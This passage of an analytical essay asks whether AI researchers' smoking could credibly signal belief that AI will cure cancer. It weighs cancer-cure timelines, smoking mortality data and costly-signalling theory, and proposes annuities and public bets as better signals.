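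On the same day, the company raised $5 billion, after raising $2.1 billion in May. Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, calls these the two largest cash infusions in biotech this year. Investors are clearly willing to wait. A one-year delay is normal in drug development and is weak evidence about what AI will achieve by 2060, but it counts somewhat against a forecast that all disease might be gone by about 2035.

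There is also modest evidence that AI helps more with designing molecules than with understanding disease. Researchers at the Boston Consulting Group counted AI-discovered drugs that had completed trials by the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether the drug works, four of ten succeeded, which is about average. Ten drugs are too few to be sure, but we would expect these results if AI could already make a safe molecule and still often picked the wrong target, as Ricks's blank page implies.

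The quickest benefit for smokers may be earlier detection rather than a drug. Angelo mentions Sybil, an AI model from 2023 that accurately predicted the risk of lung cancer over the next six years from a single chest scan. If doctors found nearly every lung cancer before it spread, five-year survival could rise from 28% towards 65% with today's treatments. The real gain would be smaller, because screening also finds slow tumors that would never have killed anyone, and finding a tumor sooner makes survival look longer even if the patient dies on the same day. Still, a large American trial showed that regular scans without AI cut lung cancer deaths among heavy smokers by 20%, and AI could make such scans cheaper and more accurate.

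### What a new smoker would need

Lung cancer usually takes decades to appear, and the typical American patient is about 70 at diagnosis. The table uses the example of someone who starts smoking at 30 in 2026. It shows the share of lung cancer diagnoses that occur before each age, rounded from national figures.

| Smoker's age | Year | Share of lung cancer diagnoses before this age |
|---|---|---|
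| 45 | 2041 | 1% |
| 55 | 2051 | 5% |
| 65 | 2061 | 25% |
| 75 | 2071 | 60% |
| 85 | 2081 | 90% |

If anything, someone who starts smoking at 30 should reach a given level of risk later than the table suggests. Risk depends heavily on how many years a person has smoked, and many of today's patients started in their teens.

So a smoker who gets lung cancer will most likely get it between about 2050 and 2080, and what medicine can do in the 2030s hardly matters. Amodei could be wrong by decades and a cure could still arrive in time. If powerful AI arrived in 2046 instead of 2026, and then took 20 years rather than ten to deliver the progress he predicts, that progress would be complete in 2066, before more than half of the diagnoses.

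Ordinary progress would also help. If a new drug takes ten years to test, there is time for about four generations of drugs by 2066, each building on the last. Four generations ago, in the 1980s, doctors had no immunotherapy or targeted drugs for lung cancer, and only about one patient in eight survived for five years. The rate has a little more than doubled since then. If it doubled again by 2066, with AI contributing no more than past technology did, it would reach 56%, and 44% of patients would still die within five years.

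AI therefore has to beat the historical trend, but by much less than Amodei predicts. If AI doubled the pace of research, it would fit 80 years of progress into the 40 that the smoker has. Such a doubling seems quite likely, given how fast AI has improved, and it's the main reason to put the chance of something close to a cure by the late 2060s above 50%.

The main reason not to put the probability much higher is that lung cancer may be unusually hard to cure. Amodei himself says that cancer is "extremely varied and adaptive" and likely to be the hardest of the major diseases to destroy completely. Tumors with the most mutations could well resist treatment longest, and heavy smokers tend to have heavily mutated tumors. But heavily mutated cells also look more foreign to the immune system, so immunotherapy tends to work better against them, and future immunotherapies might turn the mutations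 into an advantage.

The forecast also depends on AI development continuing. Governments could slow it down, as Amodei and many of his colleagues have asked them to, or the technology could stall before it becomes good at biology. An AI catastrophe of the kind Jacob Coxon fears would kill the smoker regardless of any progress on cancer.

A cure would also have to arrive before the particular smoker needs it. Around one in twenty lung cancer patients is under 55, and a smoker who is 30 now and falls ill at 50 would need treatment in 2046. By then doctors might be able to cure only some lung cancers, and the smoker can't know at 30 which kind they would get.

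## Would the bet make sense, and would it prove belief?

The bet makes little sense, because cancer causes only about 37% of the deaths from smoking. Someone who is 90% sure that a cure will arrive in time still faces about two-thirds of the risk of dying from smoking. Smoking would also be poor proof of that belief, because a skeptic's risk is only about one and a half times a believer's, and many people give the risk little weight for reasons unrelated to cancer research.

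### What would kill a smoker after a cancer cure?

TechSpot objected that smoking causes several kinds of cancer, that new treatments have to go through trials, and that smoking causes many other fatal conditions. The last objection is the strongest because it would hold even if AI cured every cancer tomorrow.

A smoker making this bet needs to know how much of the harm from smoking is cancer. Smoking causes 87% of American lung cancer deaths, according to the federal health department, HHS, but that figure doesn't measure cancer's share of the total harm. The table uses annual averages for 2005 to 2009 from *Tobacco-Related Mortality*, by the CDC, the main US public health agency.

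| Cause of death | Deaths a year from smoking | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 127,700 | 29% |
| Other cancers | 36,000 | 8% |
| Heart disease, stroke, other vascular disease and diabetes | 160,600 | 37% |
| Lung diseases other than cancer | 113,100 | 26% |

Most of the deaths in the last row are from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which includes emphysema and chronic bronchitis. The table leaves out about 41,000 deaths a year from secondhand smoke.

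These figures are old, but they seem to be the latest official ones that divide the deaths by cause. The Office of the Surgeon General's *Eliminating Tobacco-Related Disease and Death* (2024) estimates that smoking killed at least 473,300 Americans a year between 2010 and 2018. It gives only a total for all causes because the samples were too small to separate the diseases within each population group. Including deaths from secondhand smoke, the report's estimate is more than 490,000 a year, about one in five American deaths.

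Heart disease kills so many smokers partly because it's so common. Among Americans who have ever smoked, smoking accounts for 52% of cancer deaths but 35% of deaths from cardiovascular disease, according to *Association Between Smoking, Smoking Cessation, and Mortality by Race, Ethnicity, and Sex*. Because so many of them die of cardiovascular disease, that smaller share comes to about as many deaths as smoking causes through cancer.

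The German study *Smoking history, eligibility for lung cancer screening and risk of death* tests TechSpot's objection more directly. It found that men who had smoked recently died from causes other than lung cancer at 2.4 times the rate of men who had never smoked. For women, the rate was 1.8 times as high. Other differences between smokers and non-smokers, such as drinking, may explain some of that gap, but it is far too large for a cure for lung cancer to make smoking safe.

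The CDC estimates that smokers lose an average of 10 or more years of life. That estimate best fits people who start young and never stop. In *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, Jha (2020) says that the risks are substantially smaller for people who don't start early in life. A researcher who starts smoking cigarettes at 30 would therefore probably lose less than a decade.

### How much safer is a believer?

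Suppose cancer causes a share *s* of the deaths from smoking, and a cure arrives in time with probability *p*. The smoker's remaining risk, as a fraction of the original, is then

1 − *s* × *p*

With *s* at 0.37, a believer who puts *p* at 0.9 still faces about 66% of the risk, and a skeptic who puts it at 0.1 faces about 96%. If smoking normally takes ten years off a life, the believer should expect to lose 6.6 years and the skeptic 9.6. If *p* is about 0.5, which is closer to what the evidence supports for the late 2060s, the expected loss is still about eight years.

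After the age of about 35, each extra day of smoking takes four to six hours off a person's healthy life, according to *Tobacco smoking*. At five hours, the believer expects to lose about three hours and 20 minutes per day of smoking, and the skeptic about four hours and 50 minutes. So a smoker who is nearly certain of a cancer cure expects to lose an hour and a half less per day than a smoker who is nearly certain there won't be one.

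Sankar's imaginary smoker says that his chips are all in. A poker player who goes all in can win the pot, but the smoker wins nothing extra if AI cures cancer, because colleagues who never smoked get the cure too. He has only lost less than he might have. For smoking to make sense, he has to get something else out of it, such as pleasure, a relaxed chat outside the door or the admiration of other researchers.

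The formula treats a cure as all or nothing and ignores the suffering caused by cancer and its treatment. It also assumes that each death shortens life by the same number of years, and that smokers in 2065 will die of the same things as smokers in 2005. The last assumption could be wrong in the believer's favor. If treatment for heart disease improves faster than treatment for cancer, cancer will cause a larger share of the remaining deaths. But even if *s* rose to one half, the believer would keep 55% of the risk.

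The most serious simplification errs in the other direction, because a smoker who survives lung cancer still has a damaged heart and lungs and may soon die of those instead. *Contributions of major smoking-related diseases to reduction in life expectancy* estimates what would happen if nobody in China died of cancer. In cities, male smokers would gain 3.15 years of life and male non-smokers 2.41, so a perfect cure would narrow the gap between them by only about nine months. Chinese smokers don't die of the same mix of diseases as American ones, so the figure may not apply to Americans, but it suggests that the formula makes smoking look like a better bet than it is.

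### What makes a signal convincing?

A person could know that the bet is bad and make it anyway to impress other people, which is how Sankar described it. Economists and biologists have studied this kind of behavior for half a century. They call an act a costly signal if it shows a belief or quality because someone who lacked that belief or quality would lose too much by doing it.

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when this succeeds. In his main example, an employer can't tell which applicants are worth 1 to the employer and which are worth 2. All of them can get an education, which is assumed not to make anyone better at the job. An amount *y* of education costs the weaker applicants *y* but the stronger ones only *y*/2, perhaps because the stronger ones find studying easier.

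The employer decides to pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. Qualifying therefore raises an applicant's pay by 1. The weaker applicants won't get the education if *y\** is more than 1, since it would cost them more than the raise. The stronger ones, for whom it costs *y\**/2, will get it as long as *y\** is less than 2. So any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants perfectly. If the employer asks for less than 1, everybody qualifies, and if it asks for more than 2, nobody does.

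Two years later, the biologist Zahavi proposed in *Mate Selection* (1975) that animals do something similar. One of his examples was the peacock, whose long, bright tail helps predators see and catch him. Only a very fit male can survive with such a tail, so a female who prefers long tails ends up with a fit mate. Zahavi argued that such a handicap is "a simple way to exclude bluff", though he presented his examples as possible explanations, not as proof.

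Zahavi's idea, now known as the handicap principle, is still disputed. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call it erroneous and reject the claim that signals are honest because they are costly. Their objection fits Spence's example, in which education works as a signal because it costs the two groups different amounts. A researcher who burned $1,000 in front of his colleagues would send an expensive signal, but a skeptic could send it for the same $1,000, so his colleagues would learn only that he could afford to lose the money.

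Smoking is certainly a handicap in Zahavi's sense, but a lifelong smoker who is still healthy at 75 has shown that he has a tough body, not that he believes AI will cure cancer. That evidence also takes about 40 years to appear, which is too late to impress the colleagues he had in mind.

### Does smoking separate believers from skeptics?

Call the full cost of smoking *C*, meaning the cost to someone who expects no cure at all, and suppose colleagues reward a smoker with admiration worth *R*. The believer smokes if *R* is more than 0.66*C*, and the skeptic smokes if it is more than 0.96*C*. Smoking therefore separates them only if

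0.66*C* < *R* < 0.96*C*

If the admiration is worth less than that, neither of them smokes, and if it is worth more, both do.

That range isn't tiny, but if *C* is ten years of life, the good opinion of other researchers has to be worth between 6.6 and 9.6 years to fall within it. Hardly anyone values it that highly, so if researchers weighed the risk carefully, almost none would smoke to impress each other.

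Most people don't weigh the lost years carefully, which makes smoking harder to read as a sign of belief. To a skeptic who cares half as much as other people about what happens after 65, smoking feels like a loss of 4.8 years, compared with 6.6 for a careful believer. He would therefore take up smoking for a smaller reward than the believer would. In Spence's example, the signal is twice as burdensome for weaker applicants as for stronger ones, but smoking is only 1.45 times as burdensome for a careful skeptic as for a careful believer. Ordinary differences in how much people care about their health or enjoy a cigarette could easily outweigh that gap.

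The signal is also easy to fake, because a skeptic would only have to smoke in front of colleagues. Jha estimates that smoking causes about one death per million cigarettes smoked in the United States. At that rate, someone who smoked five a week at parties for ten years, or 2,600 in total, would have about a 1 in 400 chance of dying from them. The true risk may be higher, since light smoking seems to harm the heart more than the number of cigarettes would suggest. Still, many ambitious skeptics would accept a risk of that size if it helped their careers.

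Some researchers also smoke for ordinary reasons. Suppose 4% smoke whatever they believe about AI, and another 2% of those who expect AI to cure cancer smoke to show that belief. If half of all researchers hold the belief, a colleague who sees one smoking should raise the probability that the smoker holds it from 50% to 60%. That is some evidence, but much less than someone risking their health to show their belief would want.

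Outside AI, smokers are slightly less hopeful than other people that cancer can be cured. *Smoking is associated with pessimistic and avoidant beliefs about cancer* (Quaife, McEwen and colleagues, 2015) analyzed a telephone survey of 6,965 people aged 50 or over in the United Kingdom. Among current smokers, 87% agreed that cancer can often be cured, compared with 90% of former smokers and 91% of people who had never smoked. Smokers were also more likely to call a cancer diagnosis a death sentence (34% compared with 24%). The differences remained after the researchers allowed for education, health and experience of cancer. Young researchers in San Francisco may well be different, but a stranger who sees someone smoking has no reason to guess that they are optimistic about medicine.

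The smoker can explain himself, as the one in Sankar's story does, but smokers were already using this explanation before the AI boom. Guillaumier, Bonevski and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Exempting Beliefs and Intention to Quit Smoking*, surveyed 354 smokers at a welfare agency in Sydney in 2012. Thirty-five of them (9.9%) agreed that medicine would be able to cure cancer and the other harms of smoking by the time they were likely to suffer from them.

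The researchers classify this as a "bulletproof" belief, one of several kinds of belief that help people justify smoking when they know it is harmful. Smokers who had no plans to quit held such beliefs more strongly. But as Guillaumier and colleagues point out, the survey can't show which came first, and people who don't want to quit may adopt the beliefs afterward. The same could be true of an AI researcher. If he started smoking because of stress and later decided that AI would cure cancer, the belief is an excuse, and his colleagues can't tell that just from the fact that he smokes.

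### Who else would find smoking cheap?

The smoker's best defense is that he probably expects AI to cure more than cancer. Amodei, for example, predicts cures for most diseases and thinks cancer will be among the hardest. Anyone who agrees with him should expect heart disease to be curable too. The table shows how much of the full harm of smoking remains for a believer (90% sure) and a skeptic (10% sure) as the expected cure covers more diseases.

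| What AI is supposed to cure | Cost to a believer | Cost to a skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer only | 74% | 97% |
| All cancers | 66% | 96% |
| All cancers, heart and vascular disease, and diabetes | 33% | 93% |
| Everything that smoking causes | 10% | 90% |

In the last row, the skeptic expects to lose nine times as much from smoking as the believer does, so smoking could separate them quite well. But it would then signal faith in a cure for nearly everything, and Sankar's smoker mentions only cancer. Emphysema might also be harder to fix than a blocked artery. According to *Tobacco smoking*, people who quit go back to losing lung function at the normal rate for their age but don't regain what they have lost, so a cure would have to rebuild the lung.

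Someone who plans to quit in a few years also risks little. The CDC says that people who stop before 40 cut their risk of dying from a smoking-related disease by about 90%. Quitting later also helps a great deal. *Smoking Cessation and Short- and Longer-Term Mortality* (Cho, Brill and colleagues, 2024) combined data from four national studies and found that former smokers who had stopped for ten years or more avoided losing about ten years of life, and survived about as well as people who had never smoked. Even those who had stopped for less than three years avoided losing about five.

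After a smoker quits, the risk of cancer lasts longer than the risk of heart disease. According to *Tobacco smoking*, the extra risk of a heart attack halves within a year, while the risk of cancer stays roughly where it was when the person stopped. In *Cigarette smoking in childhood and risk of all-cause and cause-specific mortality*, people who had quit in their thirties were no more likely to die of cardiovascular disease than people who had never smoked, but 17% more likely to die of cancer. So a cancer cure would remove a larger share of the remaining risk for a former smoker than for a current one, though quitting would already have removed most of the danger.

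This makes a believer's smoking easy for a skeptic to imitate. If the skeptic is certain that he will quit before 40, he loses about a tenth of *C* by smoking. If he gives himself a 90% chance of quitting in time and would otherwise smoke for life, his expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1, or 19% of *C*. That is far below the 66% expected loss for a believer who plans to keep smoking.

Nicotine is addictive, and he may be badly wrong about having a 90% chance of quitting in time. In the Sydney survey, 82% of the smokers said they were seriously thinking of quitting within six months, and 73% were unhappy about being smokers or hated it. These were poor people with a lot of other problems, and a well-paid researcher might find quitting easier. If his real chance of quitting in time is 50%, his expected loss is 55% of *C*. But the signal depends on what he expects when he starts smoking, and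 new smokers tend to think they can stop.

Finally, we can put numbers on TechSpot's suggestion that some smokers may expect AI to leave them no future. Let *d* be the chance that AI kills the smoker before smoking can. The cost of smoking is then

(1 − *d*) × (1 − *s* × *p*)

If someone gives a cancer cure only a 10% chance but puts *d* at 31%, his expected harm from smoking is 66% of *C*, the same as the believer's. If he puts *d* any higher, his expected harm is lower than the believer's. Some prominent people, including Scott Alexander, give estimates of *d* near 31%. Jacob Coxon's estimate of 10% would leave the skeptic's expected harm at about 87% of *C*.

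So researchers could smoke because they expect AI to save them or because they expect it to kill them. If smoking shows anything about their views, it is probably that they believe AI will be immensely powerful, which Sankar saw as the belief behind both expectations. Smoking is very weak evidence of whether they think AI will turn out well.

### What would show more?

A researcher who wanted to prove his faith in AI medicine could buy a deferred annuity, which pays nothing until the buyer reaches, say, 95 and then pays an income for life. If an insurer sets the price on the assumption that 10% of buyers will live that long, and the researcher thinks his own chance is 50%, the annuity is worth about five times as much to him as to a skeptic. That gap between believer and skeptic is much larger than the one smoking produces, and buying an annuity doesn't harm his health.

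An annuity would show faith in long lives rather than in a cancer cure specifically. In the Chinese study, removing cancer gave non-smoking men in cities only 2.41 more years, which wouldn't get many of them to 95. Other financial choices are as ambiguous as smoking. A researcher who stops saving for retirement may think AI will kill everybody by then, or make everybody rich.

Career choices are easier for colleagues to see. Joining a leading AI laboratory doesn't prove much, because the pay is so high that a skeptic would also take the job. In Spence's terms, the reward is greater than the cost for both the believer and the skeptic. Giving up the pay is more informative. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is decent evidence that he meant his warning, since he would have given up more by leaving if he had thought the work was safe. Someone who was sure that AI could cure cancer might similarly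 take a large pay cut to work on it. But people also leave good jobs because of boredom or a bad manager, so a career move is clearest when the person gives the reason in advance and sticks to it for years.

Public bets are probably the best option, because the two sides can state exactly what they disagree about. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. Caplan paid up front because Yudkowsky couldn't collect if the world ended. The amount is small, but the bet clearly showed that Yudkowsky was more worried than Caplan.

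A bet about cancer could be just as clear. A believer could offer a bet on five-year survival for lung cancer that has spread to distant organs, which is now about 10%. The believer would win $300 if official statistics show survival of 80% or more by the end of 2045, and pay $700 if they don't. Someone who gives this a 90% chance expects to gain $200 on average, while someone who gives it a 10% chance expects to lose $600. The offer makes financial sense only for a person who puts the chance above 70%. The believer expects to profit from the bet itself, so the offer doesn't depend on anyone's admiration.

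Nineteen years is a long time to wait for $300, and $700 means little to a well-paid researcher, who might risk it for the publicity. Larger stakes would reduce both problems. The two sides could also bet on something sooner, such as whether the FDA will approve a clearly AI-designed cancer drug by 2030, though the result would be weaker evidence about a cure.

People who forecast often may not need to stake much. Spence notes that job applicants apply for jobs too rarely to build a reputation for reliability, and that the cost of a signal takes the place of one. An AI researcher who stays in the field for decades can build that reputation. If he published his probability of a lung cancer cure by 2045 every year, along with forecasts that come due sooner, colleagues could check how often he had been right.
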